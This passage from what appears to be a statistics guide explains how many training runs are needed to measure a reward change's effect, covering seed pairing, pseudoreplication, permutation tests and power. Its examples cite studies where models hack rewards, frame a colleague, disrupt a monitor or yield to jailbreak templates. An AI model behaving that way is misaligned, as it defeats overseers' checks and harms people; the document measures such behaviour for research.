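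This is the formula with ρ = 32/51, or about 0.63, at which pairing gives the same precision as training 2.7 times as many independent runs. Chang and colleagues put the typical distance between one model and the average for its dataset at 3.44 percentage points, so pairing would reduce the standard deviation of the difference from about 4.9 to 3.0 points.

Also sharing the post-training seed might remove much of the remaining variation. Chang and colleagues repeated the safety training of 12 models from the same base model with the same seed, changing only how they spread part of the work over the processors. The refusal profiles had a corrected correlation of 0.9999, and the average failure rate typically moved by about 0.6 points, compared with the 3 points expected for different seeds. Rounding differences had little effect here, although they almost erase the benefit of a shared seed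 in pretraining.

But this is a best case for pairing, because both versions of each model had the same training data and objective, and the safety training involved no reinforcement learning.

The judge model often mislabelled refusals as compliance, so Chang and colleagues also labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. Models that shared a base model again agreed more closely than models that did not, by 0.156 with the hand labels and 0.203 with the judge's labels.

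### One base model or several

The calculation with 102 and 38 units assumes that changing the reward has the same effect on every base model. If the effect differs between base models, pairs from a single base model show the effect for that model only, however many pairs there are. That may be enough for a company that wants to repair one model, but a researcher who wants to know what a reward does in general needs several base models.

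Let the effect of the reward vary between base models with variance τ². With m base models and k pairs from each, the variance of the estimated average effect is

τ²/m + 38/(mk)

More pairs from the same base model reduce only the second term. If τ² is 20 units, which is an invented figure, 12 pairs can give quite different precision:

| Design | Variance of the estimated effect |
|---|---|
| 1 base model, 12 pairs | 23.2 units |
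| 3 base models, 4 pairs each | 9.8 units |
| 12 base models, 1 pair each | 4.8 units |

The 12 observed differences could agree closely and still differ from the general effect, because they all come from a single base model and don't show how another would respond.

Bouthillier and colleagues describe the same problem for estimates of an algorithm's average performance. Runs that share a fixed source of randomness have correlated errors, and training more of them does not average those errors away. When they varied only the initial weights, 100 runs gave an estimate no more precise than about two fully independent runs, even on the most favourable of their five tasks. They recommend varying as many sources of randomness as possible. A lab can do this and still use pairing if it matches everything within a pair and changes as much as it can between pairs.

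However, adding base models takes a lot of compute. Each of Chang and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 745 processor-hours, compared with 30 for post-training one model, so even at 1 billion parameters, a new base model took as much compute as about 25 rounds of post-training. They avoided most of this pretraining because the 75 original base models were already public.

Using fewer models can also reverse the result of a comparison. When Chang and colleagues compared two pretraining datasets using one model for each, in 23.4% of cases the failure rates were in the opposite order from the one they found with all six models per dataset.

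### When the reward changes the training data

In supervised training, paired runs can see the same examples in the same order throughout, but in reinforcement learning the policy produces its own training data. The two runs begin with the same policy, so with the same seed and exact arithmetic they produce the same first attempts. They stay identical until the first attempt that the two rewards score differently. For example, if the flawed reward gives credit for a certain hack, the runs don't diverge until the model first tries it.

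After that the policies differ slightly, and identical random numbers no longer guarantee identical attempts. A language model chooses each word by comparing a random number with the probabilities of the possible words. If a word has a probability of 0.500 in one run and 0.501 in the other, a model that draws 0.5005 will choose that word in the second run but not in the first. Even if this happens to only one word in a thousand, 63% of 1,000-word attempts will contain at least one change (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Everything after the changed word then continues from a different text. Similarly, a maze agent that turns left instead of right will see different parts of the maze from then on.

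Paired runs can also stop using the same random numbers for the same choices. If a single generator supplies the whole program and an attempt in one run is a word longer than the matching attempt in the other, every later random choice in that run will use a different number, including choices unrelated to the reward. Bouthillier and colleagues struggled to seed parts of their programs separately because their software used one global generator. A lab can reduce the problem by using separate generators for the data order and the attempts, and by restarting the second from a known seed at each attempt. Both runs then get the same problems in the same order, although their answers can still differ.

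Matching should therefore weaken as training continues, and faster if the two rewards disagree early and often. If Kwok and colleagues' results carry over to reinforcement learning, runs that separate late may remain more alike than runs that separate at the start. But the reward keeps affecting training after the runs separate, and none of the experiments above measured ρ between two rewards.

Using the same seed number in both arms does not guarantee that pairing reduces the variance of the difference between them. In Golechha and colleagues' experiment, adding hints to the prompt changed Olmo-7B's framing rate by −21 points with seed 1 and +32 points with seed 2. The standard deviation of these two differences is 37 points, compared with 27 if the four runs are treated as independent. Two pairs are too few to show that ρ is negative, because any two pairs with different scores in both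 arms give an estimated correlation of exactly +1 or −1. A lab should therefore estimate its uncertainty from the differences it observes, using a test for paired data, rather than from a value of ρ taken from another experiment.

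## Measuring an effect when each training run counts as one observation

If a lab trains one model on a flawed reward and one on the corrected reward, then asks each 5,000 questions, it has 10,000 answers but only two training runs. All of a model's answers come from the same weights, so random variation in its training affects every one of them.

In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues compare a trained agent to a single laboratory rat and the algorithm that trained it to the rat's subspecies. To find out how well the subspecies learns mazes, researchers have to test many rats, because individuals differ.

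Even a thorough test of one model can reveal little about another trained with a different seed. For their refusal tests, Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts built from 91 attack templates, which are standard texts for getting round a model's safety training. They collected 20 responses to each prompt from every model, or more than 24,000 responses per model. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on a model with a different pretraining seed in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when only the post-training seed differed.

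Pseudoreplication means counting dependent observations as independent ones. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a million data packets recorded in one simulation of a wireless network, which are one experimental unit observed a million times. It recommends reducing each independent run to one number and computing every test and interval from those numbers.

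### How far more answers help

Let σ be the standard deviation of the runs' underlying behaviour rates, and v the variance of a single answer from a given model. With n independent runs in each arm and m answers from each run, the variance of the difference between the arms is

Var(difference) = 2 ( σ²/n + v/(nm) )

More runs reduce both terms, while more answers per run reduce only the second.

Suppose σ is 0.10 and the models show the behaviour in 30% of their answers. For a yes-or-no behaviour, v is about 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With one run per arm and 100 answers from each, the variance is 2 × (0.01 + 0.0021) = 0.0242, and the standard error is its square root, 0.156. An analyst who considers only the noise in the answers gets √(2 × 0.0021) = 0.065, less than half the correct figure. Even with unlimited answers, the standard error would still be √(2 × 0.01) = 0.141.

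This limit can also be expressed as a number of answers. If each answer came from a different run, 21 answers would estimate the behaviour rate with a variance of 0.21/21 = 0.01, the same variance that remains with unlimited answers from a single run. Answers from one run, however many there are, therefore provide at most as much evidence about the reward as 21 answers from 21 runs.

Ignoring σ does more damage as the lab collects more answers. The table assumes that the reward has no effect and that the lab tests for a difference at the usual 5% level, using answer noise alone:

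| Answers per run | Standard error from answers alone | Actual standard error | How often the test finds an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.065 | 0.156 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.143 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.142 | 93% |

Any two models differ a little, and with enough answers the test will detect that difference, so detecting it does not show that the reward caused it.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, found a similar pattern in cross-validation, where researchers split a dataset into parts and, for each part, test a model trained on the others. The results are not independent because the training sets overlap. In simulations with ten parts and no real difference, the two most common tests gave false positives about 19% of the time. Repeating the whole procedure 30 times on the same data raised the figure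 to 77%. Of 210 published studies the team examined, 97% used a test that assumes independence.

Whether a result looks significant can depend on what counts as one observation. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) reports one comparison in two ways. The difference is significant when 90 pairs of results are treated as independent, but this overstates the effective sample size about tenfold, partly because some of the results are two readings of the same trained run. With the proper count, the same average difference is not significant.

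The share of variation that comes from evaluation noise depends on the behaviour and the test. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two kinds of small agent, one with a memory and one without, to pick up a red ball in a grid world, using the same 30 seeds for both. Each finished agent was then tested three more times with new sampling seeds. Evaluation noise accounted for 25% of the variance in the gap between the two kinds of agent, and real differences between runs accounted for the rest. Testing each agent three times instead of once would therefore cut the variance in that gap by only about a sixth.

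A yes-or-no summary of the same runs behaved very differently. Reveron-Fonseca counted an agent as having learned the task if it passed a success threshold, usually 75%, in two consecutive tests during training. This yes-or-no result was 76% evaluation noise, and repeating the tests changed it for 8 of the 30 agents with a memory.

Noise also dominates in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which sorted training problems by difficulty, based on a model's sampled responses, and found that the sorting differed between training seeds. Sampling new responses from one unchanged model reproduced about 81% of the disagreement with 32 responses per problem, and 74% with 128. A lab can find out whether noise dominates its own results by testing its finished models again, which takes far less compute than training new ones.

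The choice of test questions also adds error. If both arms answer the same questions, question difficulty largely cancels out of the comparison, but it still matters for claims about new questions. With only 64 test mazes, Reveron-Fonseca could not have estimated to within 5 points how often the agents without a memory would succeed on new mazes, no matter how many agents he trained.

### Sampling seeds and checkpoints

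Papers on language models often average results over seeds without retraining the model. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine trained models 20 times each on mathematics problems, changing only the seed used to sample answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between tests. The variation was largest on AIME'24, a competition with 30 problems, where one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

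The top figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because with 30 independent problems the standard deviation cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. Even so, the noise was large enough to account for the improvements several papers had claimed from further training of one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluations on tests this small.

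However, a sampling seed changes a model's answers but not its weights, so averaging over sampling seeds reduces v/(nm) in the formula but not σ²/n. DeepSeek averages its published scores over 64 evaluations, so they measure one trained model precisely. A paper that reports results over ten seeds should therefore make clear whether they come from ten trained models or ten tests of one model.

Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, are not independent runs either. An agent that has learned to move right by step 900 will usually still move right at step 1,000. *Signal and Noise* (2025) distinguishes seed noise, the standard deviation of final scores across separate runs, from checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise, which is measured over the last few checkpoints of one run. It proposes using checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise as a substitute for seed noise in large models, which are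 too expensive to train repeatedly. That substitute would be risky in a retraining comparison, because a run that has settled on the wrong goal may vary little between checkpoints even when another run settles on the intended goal.

Checkpoints can still be useful if the analysis tracks which run each came from. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements, either giving each run its own baseline or calculating standard errors by run. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) keeps training seeds, points along one run and repeated generations separate from one another. In a retraining comparison, it is simpler to average each run's last few checkpoints into one score, using the same method for both arms.

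Picking the most striking checkpoint would bias the comparison. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined CURL, a game-playing method whose published scores were the best of ten evaluations during training. When they scored an earlier method the same way, that method scored far higher than CURL. The highest of ten independent, equally noisy readings is about 1.5 standard deviations above their average. A lab that compares the worst checkpoint of each run with the flawed reward to the last checkpoint of each run with the corrected reward will tend to find an improvement even if the reward made no difference.

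### Four runs against five

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny) analyses the same results both by answer and by run. It tests whether training a model on about 56,000 documents that excuse reward hacking, before the model learns to hack, prevents broader misalignment. Each model's misalignment score averages ten numbers: eight ratings from an automated audit and two rates, each measured over 100 samples, at which the model framed a colleague and disrupted a monitor.

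Jose and Stastny calculated the error bars in their main figure by pooling the evaluation results from all the runs in a condition and resampling them. The bars show how precisely they measured the models they had. In an appendix, they acknowledge that this can underestimate the variation between runs, and they repeat the analysis with one score per run. The four runs trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55. The five runs without documents or any other countermeasure scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

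They compared the two groups with a permutation test. If the documents had no effect, all nine scores would come from the same distribution, and any four of them would be equally likely to belong to the document runs. The number of ways to choose four scores out of nine is

9! / (4! × 5!) = 126

For each of these groupings, the test computes the difference between the two group averages. The p-value is the share of groupings whose difference, in either direction, is at least as large as the observed one. Here the document runs have the four highest scores, so no other grouping gives as large a difference in that direction. The opposite grouping, with the four lowest scores in place of the four highest, gives a smaller difference because the groups are unequal in size. Only the observed grouping counts, so p = 1/126, or 0.008.

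This p-value, 1/126, is the smallest that a comparison of four runs with five can produce, because the observed grouping always counts as one of the 126 possible groupings. If the document runs had all scored 0.9 and the others 0.1, p would still be 1/126. When Jose and Stastny leave out the monitor test, p rises to 2/126, or 0.016.

Holt and Sullivan (2023), in *Permutation tests for experimental data*, work through a similar example from economics, with three sessions of a simulated share market in one condition and four in the other. They treat each session's average price as one observation, because the traders in a session influence one another. The group means differ by 0.72. Of the 35 possible groupings, only one other gives a difference at least as large in either direction (−0.73), so the two-sided p-value is 2/35, or 0.057, even though all three averages in the first condition are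 higher than all four in the second.

With larger arms, there may be too many groupings to check them all. Twenty runs per arm, for example, allow about 138 billion. A computer can check a random sample instead, but *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) explains that the observed grouping must be counted along with the sampled ones. If none of 9,999 sampled groupings is as extreme as the observed one, the p-value is 1/10,000, not zero.

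The permutation test provides good evidence that the two groups in *Shallow Beliefs* differ, but it does not measure by how much. The highest and lowest scores imply that the difference in means is between 0.08 and 0.23. Part of that difference existed before reinforcement learning, mostly because the documents alone raised the monitor-disruption rate from about 0 to about 0.9. When the monitor-disruption test is excluded, the document model scored 0.033 higher before reinforcement learning and 0.134 higher afterwards, so about 0.10 of the difference arose while the models were learning to hack.

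All four document runs also appear to start from a single document-trained model. If so, the test shows that this particular model becomes more misaligned than the original Llama when it learns to hack. Repeating the document training might have produced a model that reacts differently.

### When the runs come in pairs

If a lab pairs its runs by seed, a sign-flip test can swap labels only within a pair, which reverses the sign of that pair's difference. With n pairs there are 2ⁿ patterns of signs, all equally likely if the reward has no effect. The test computes the average difference under each pattern. The p-value is smallest when every pair favours the same arm. Only the observed pattern and the one with every sign reversed then give an average that far from zero, so the two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ.

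For independent runs in arms of equal size, the smallest two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of groupings, because swapping the labels of the two arms always gives an equally large difference. The two tests have quite different limits:

| Runs per arm | Smallest p-value, independent runs | Smallest p-value, paired runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
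| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

A lab with five pairs of runs cannot get below the usual 5% threshold with a two-sided sign-flip test, even if the correction removes the failure completely for every seed. Ten independent runs, five per condition, could have given p = 0.008. Pairing still makes the estimate more precise if paired scores tend to rise and fall together, but it leaves only 32 sign patterns to compare instead of 252 groupings.

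The simplest solution is to train a sixth pair. If the lab cannot train one, a paired t-test can give a lower p-value, but it assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which is doubtful if each run either learns the wrong goal or does not. Treating the paired runs as independent is cautious when the seed-level correlation ρ is positive and overconfident when it is negative, and five pairs are too few to establish the sign of ρ. The lab should choose its test before seeing the scores.

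With yes-or-no outcomes, even fewer pairs may be useful. If both runs in a pair fail, or neither does, the difference is zero and flipping its sign changes nothing. If the runs disagree in only four of ten pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value from a sign-flip test is 2/2⁴ = 0.125.

*Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026) points out that sign-flip tests also depend on the pairs being exchangeable in sign, and that reusing seed labels across experimental conditions does not make those conditions independent replicates. A lab that trains the same five pairs of seeds at two model sizes should not analyse them as ten independent pairs.

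When every pair favours the same arm, a sign-flip p-value depends only on the number of pairs. In ten pairs of runs by Reveron-Fonseca, agents with a memory beat small agents without one by 34.1 points. Their lead was only 4.5 points over a version that had its memory erased at every step but could see how much time had passed. They were ahead on all ten seeds in both comparisons, so p = 2/1,024, or 0.002, each time. The first gap alone would suggest that memory helps a lot, but the second suggests that most of the benefit came from keeping track of time.

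### Which measure of the effect to report

A p-value therefore needs a measure of the effect next to it. Four are common:

- the difference between the mean scores of the two arms
- the difference between their failure rates, where a run fails if its score passes a stated threshold
- the probability that a random run from one arm scores higher than a random run from the other
- the difference between robust averages, such as the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarter of the scores

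They can disagree sharply. The table compares them in three invented cases with 20 runs per arm, where a run's score is how often it misbehaves and a run fails if its score is above 50%:

| | A few bad runs disappear | Every run improves slightly | Every run crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward | 16 runs at 5%, 4 runs at 80% | 20 runs at 7% | 20 runs at 52% |
| Corrected reward | 20 runs at 5% | 20 runs at 5% | 20 runs at 48% |
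| Difference in means | 15 points | 2 points | 4 points |
| Difference in failure rates | 20 points | 0 | 100 points |
| Probability that a flawed-reward run scores higher | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Difference in interquartile means | 0 | 2 points | 4 points |

The difference in means estimates Δ, the average effect of the reward, and is the natural choice if harm is proportional to how often a model misbehaves. But in a small sample it can depend heavily on one extreme run, and when runs fall into clusters, the mean may not be close to any run's result.

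Failure rates suit clustered outcomes because they show how often training ends badly. However, they depend on a threshold, which can make a small change look large. In the third case, a change of 4 points looks like a complete cure. Runs close to the threshold can also cross it when the lab repeats the evaluation, as happened with the task-acquired verdict. The lab should set the threshold in advance and test borderline runs with more answers.

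A lab can estimate the probability that a run from one arm scores higher than a run from the other by comparing every run in one arm with every run in the other, counting a tie as half. A result of 50% means neither arm tends to score higher. The measure works for scores on any scale, but Agarwal and colleagues note that it ignores the size of the improvement. It is only 60% in the first case, even though the correction eliminated every serious failure, and 100% in the second, where scores changed by 2 points.

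Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean for comparing algorithms over many games, where a few games with enormous scores can dominate an ordinary mean. On a set of 26 Atari games, it needed far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement. In a safety comparison, though, the extreme runs may matter most. If fewer than a quarter of runs go badly wrong, the interquartile mean discards all of them and can therefore miss the effect. For most retraining comparisons, the difference in means and the difference in failure rates together would be more informative.

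### Intervals and individual runs

Each measure needs an interval that reflects the variation between runs. A common way to calculate one is the bootstrap, which draws runs at random from each arm, with replacement, recalculates the measure, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are only a few runs, because the bootstrap can only reuse scores that have already occurred. With four runs, its interval for an arm's mean is typically about half as wide as the standard t interval. Agarwal and colleagues checked bootstrap intervals against 200 runs of one algorithm. For the mean score on a single game, the intervals needed at least 20 to 30 runs to contain the true value close to 95% of the time, and for many games even 30 were not enough.

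The results from *Shallow Beliefs* show an extreme version of the problem. Every document run scored higher than every comparison run, so the estimated probability that a document run scores higher is 100%. Resampling the nine scores can never produce an overlap, so the bootstrap interval is 100% to 100%. But a tenth run could easily show that the true probability is lower.

Agarwal and colleagues got good intervals from about ten runs when they combined all 26 games, but they had trained a separate agent for each game in each run. Ten test scores from the same model are not independent in this way. The document runs averaged higher on all ten parts of the misalignment score, which shows that the difference was broad, but measuring ten parts does not increase the number of runs.

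Permutation tests can provide intervals too. Holt and Sullivan add a constant to every score in one group, repeat the test, and keep the constants that produce no significant difference. For the share-market data, this gives a 90% interval of 0.244 to 1.182, slightly wider than the 0.266 to 1.174 from the t distribution. The method assumes that the treatment shifts every score by the same amount, which is false if a corrected reward leaves most runs unchanged and prevents a few from failing.

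For five pairs, the same procedure with a sign-flip test gives no finite 95% interval, because p is at least 0.0625 for every constant. The highest confidence level with a finite interval is 93.75%. That interval runs from the smallest of the five differences to the largest, and listing all five is just as easy.

A plot with one dot per run lets readers check all of these measures. They can see whether the runs form clusters, whether one extreme run accounts for the difference, and how close the runs are to the failure threshold. Jose and Stastny include such a plot in their appendix, and Agarwal and colleagues urge researchers to publish the results of every run so that others can reanalyse them. If the runs are paired, a line joining each pair of dots also shows whether the correction changed the result in the same direction for every seed.

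## How many runs a comparison needs

Before training models to test a reward's effect, a lab has to decide how many runs it needs, which depends on the mistakes it wants to avoid. One is a false positive, which is finding an effect when the reward has none. The significance level, usually 5%, sets how often a valid test makes this mistake when there is no effect. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. Missing a real effect is a false negative, so power is one minus the false-negative rate. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which means missing one such effect in five.

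Let δ be the smallest effect the lab wants to detect. With n independent runs per arm, the difference between the two means has a standard error of σ√(2/n). If the reward has no effect, the difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only 5% of the time, so 1.96 standard errors is the threshold for significance. If the true effect is δ, the observed differences form a bell curve around δ, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80% power, that point has to fall on the threshold, so

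δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs per arm:

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ² ≈ 16 (σ/δ)²

Detecting an effect as large as σ, the standard deviation across seeds, takes about 16 runs per arm, and detecting one half as large takes about 63. If σ is 0.05, or 5 percentage points, effects of 5, 3 and 2 points take 16, 44 and 98 runs per arm. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the same figures for language models, except 99 instead of 98, using a σ of about 0.05 from his own training runs. He concludes that most published gains of about two points would not hold up, because they are based on one or three seeds. He also retracted his own claim that a compressed 4-bit training method matched the quality of the 16-bit version, because it was based on a single seed.

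Misbehaviour can vary much more than that. In the test where Olmo-7B could frame a colleague, σ was roughly 20 points. With a σ of 20 points, detecting a 20-point effect takes 16 runs per arm, and detecting a 10-point effect takes 63.

If the arms have different standard deviations, σ₁² + σ₀² replaces 2σ² in the formula. Mendi and Bent compared two rewards and found an average difference of 0.056, with standard deviations between seeds of about 0.091 and 0.024. If these were the true values, the comparison would have needed about 23 runs per reward.

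Pairing runs by seed multiplies the number of pairs needed by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Measuring many behaviours increases the number of runs needed, because each test is another chance of a false positive. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains language models on random rewards to find out what they can already do, uses up to 32 training seeds in a comparison. It also applies Holm's correction, in which the smallest p-value has to be below 5% divided by the number of tests. With ten behaviours, that threshold is 0.5%, and detecting an effect of one σ at that threshold takes 27 runs per arm instead of 16.

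### When σ comes from a handful of runs

The formula treats σ as known, but a lab usually has to estimate it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos), an August 2026 study that fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, trained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds. The average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, which gives an estimated σ of 4.4 points. The researchers had been interpreting effects of 6.3 points, their largest, and 3.2 points. They calculated that detecting these would take about 11 and 40 seeds per arm, respectively, and they didn't have the resources for either.

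The study's calculation uses 90% power, so it has 1.28 where the formula above has 0.84. At 80% power, the figures would be 8 and 30. But the choice of power matters much less than the uncertainty about σ, which has a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points in the study. At 90% power, detecting the 6.3-point effect would take 3 runs per arm at the lower limit and about 400 at the upper limit. Two of the three scores are nearly identical and the third is much lower, so the model may occasionally fail in a way that a bell curve describes badly.

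One additional training run overturned five conclusions the researchers had already written down. They advise repeating a run with a new seed before comparing recipes.

The table shows how precisely a pilot study measures σ if scores follow a bell curve. The last column assumes that the estimated σ leads to a plan of 16 runs per arm:

| Pilot runs | 95% interval for σ, as a multiple of the estimate | Runs per arm actually needed |
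|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 4 to 630 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 6 to 130 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 8 to 53 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 9 to 34 |

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, work through a case in which the true σ is 1 and the effect is 0.9. A lab that knew σ would choose 17 runs per arm to get 80% power in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A pilot of five runs could easily give an estimate of 0.6 for σ, and the lab would then choose 7 runs per arm, which would give a power of about 48%. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main study than the calculation gives.

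Twenty pilot runs may take more compute than the comparison itself. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) had two runs of its control condition, added the variance between them to the uncertainty from its test problems, and concluded that it could not detect differences below about 0.03. This is better than ignoring the variation between runs, as the paper's main intervals do. But two runs can have similar results by chance, in which case the true limit could be several times higher.

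The pilot also has to measure the same behaviour the study will test. In the 20 identical runs by Feng and colleagues, the rate at which models acknowledged a failed attempt varied 3.9 times as much as the share of puzzles they solved. Detecting a 10-point change in the acknowledgement rate takes about 46 runs per arm, while the same change in the share of puzzles solved would take 3 or 4. A lab that took σ from its accuracy scores would plan about a fifteenth of the runs needed for this comparison.

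Pilot runs are a poor basis for choosing δ. In another example, Colas and colleagues compared two algorithms with five runs each, found a difference of 1,382 points of reward, and planned the next study to detect an effect of that size. With ten runs per algorithm, the next study detected a difference (p = 0.0037). But the difference between two groups of five runs is noisy, and a lab is more likely to follow up a difference that chance has inflated. A better choice for δ is the smallest change that would affect the lab's decision, such as whether to adopt the corrected reward.

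### Which tests keep their error rate

Researchers in reinforcement learning began to take the number of seeds seriously after *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* split ten runs that differed only in random seed into two groups of five, and the groups looked like different treatments. The paper suggested a form of power analysis rather than a particular number of runs. The researcher multiplies one set of scores by 1.25, resamples the runs many times, and counts how often a test detects the artificial improvement. Five runs were enough for a stable combination of algorithm and task, but not for the more unstable ones.

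Colas and colleagues reproduced the false positive on the same simulated running task by comparing two groups of five runs of one algorithm. Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances, gave p = 0.031. The 95% bootstrap interval for the difference, 259 to 1,564 points, also excluded zero.

One such split could be bad luck, so they measured how often it happens. They took 42 runs of a single algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave a false positive about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The false positive rate for Welch's test was only slightly above 5%.

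A follow-up, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019), compared six tests on simulated scores with different distributions. Welch's test was again among the most reliable, but even with many runs, its false-positive rate was around 10% when only one arm's scores were skewed. Colas et al. suggest testing at the 1% level in doubtful cases.

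Rank-based tests such as the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the scores, did worse when the arms had differently shaped distributions. When one arm was skewed, adding runs made them do even worse. Correcting the reward can easily change the shape of the distribution. If the flawed reward produces two clusters of runs and the corrected reward produces one, a rank-based test may find a difference even when the averages are equal.

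The same study warns against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per arm. This seems to contradict *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023), which points out that a permutation test keeps its false-positive rate at any fixed sample size if the null hypothesis is that both arms have the same distribution. The conflict probably comes from how Colas and colleagues programmed the test. With two runs per arm, their version detected an effect of one σ 46% of the time, although an exact test of that size cannot give a p-value below 0.33. Their version seems to treat the most extreme grouping of the runs as significant however few groupings there are, so their warning does not apply to an exact test like the one in *Shallow Beliefs*.

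Their results also show that small studies often miss real effects. For an effect of one standard deviation and bell-shaped scores, the ordinary t-test had 9% power with two runs per arm, 28% with five, 56% with ten and 87% with twenty. Welch's test had about the same power with ten or twenty runs but only 4.5% with two.

### Comparing failure rates

If each run either fails or does not, the lab needs no separate estimate of σ. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate, so the two rates determine everything. To distinguish a rate of p₁ under the flawed reward from p₀ under the corrected one, the formula becomes

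n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

For failure rates of 50% and 20%, this is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.16) / 0.09, or about 36 runs per arm. The formula approximates a count of failures by a bell curve, which works badly for small counts. Fisher's exact test, which is a permutation test for yes-or-no outcomes, avoids the approximation but needs more runs:

| Failure rate, flawed reward | Failure rate, corrected reward | Runs per arm, bell-curve formula | Runs per arm, exact test (approximate) |
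|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3 | 7 |
| 50% | 20% | 36 | 45 |
| 60% | 30% | 40 | 49 |
| 20% | 5% | 73 | 88 |
| 10% | 5% | 432 | 474 |

Showing that a correction halves the rate of a rare failure takes many runs. A study would need almost a thousand to reliably detect a drop from 10% to 5%, though a drop of that size could matter a great deal to a company that trains many models.

If the underlying scores are available, comparing them may take fewer runs than comparing failure rates. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a correction shifts them so that 20% of runs are above the failure threshold instead of 50%. A comparison of means can detect this shift of 0.84σ with about 23 runs per arm instead of 36. The advantage mostly disappears if runs fall into two tight clusters, because the score then adds little to knowing which cluster a run belongs to.

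### What too few runs do to the estimate

A small study can also mislead when it does detect an effect. Suppose σ and the true effect of the reward are both 0.05, and a lab trains two runs per arm. The standard error of the difference is 0.05 × √(2/2) = 0.05, so the true effect is one standard error from zero. Even if the lab knows σ exactly, its power is 17%.

To be significant, the estimate has to be larger than 1.96 × 0.05 = 0.098. Any significant result will therefore be about twice the true effect or more. The table repeats the calculation for larger studies, again with σ known and a true effect of 5 points:

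| Runs per arm | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 9.8 points | 12.5 points |
| 5 | 35% | 6.2 points | 8.3 points |
| 10 | 61% | 4.4 points | 6.4 points |
| 16 | 81% | 3.5 points | 5.6 points |

Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this exaggeration a Type M error, for magnitude. A Type S error is a significant result with the wrong sign. In the example with two runs per arm, about 1% of significant results have the wrong sign. If the true effect were 1 point instead of 5, 28% would have the wrong sign, and the average significant estimate would be about 12 times too large.

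A lab that follows up only its significant results will keep finding that corrections work less well the second time. This may be only because the first estimate had to be large to reach significance.

These calculations require a value for the true effect, and Gelman and Carlin consider finding a reasonable one the biggest difficulty. A blog post, *Do “underpowered” tests “exaggerate” population effects?* (2022), makes a related objection. Good evidence about an effect's true size can show that an estimate exaggerates it, but low power alone cannot. A lab that finds a 12-point effect with two runs per arm therefore needs some other reason, such as earlier results with similar corrections, to think that the true effect is nearer 5 points.

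Gelman has since said that he would not use these calculations in practice and values them mainly for their rhetorical effect. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising because the original article recommends them both before and after data collection. The calculations are a useful warning before training starts, but once the results are in, an interval based on the variation between runs better shows which effects remain plausible.

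### If the model is too expensive to retrain

Sixteen runs are realistic for a maze agent that trains in 40 minutes, but not for a model that takes weeks to train on thousands of processors. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) compares designs for language models. It calls retraining every design at every size with several seeds computationally prohibitive, and repeats its runs in only one small setting. In one set of experiments, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* uses three to five seeds for models of up to 64 million parameters and one to three for models with 163 or 431 million.

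Cost is only one reason for small samples. Mathieu and colleagues looked at 18 papers that used a popular set of simulated robot tasks, all from a 2022 machine learning conference. Eleven used only three to five runs, and three used more than ten.

When runs are expensive, it makes sense to look for other sources of information, but the expense doesn't make a comparison with few runs any more informative.

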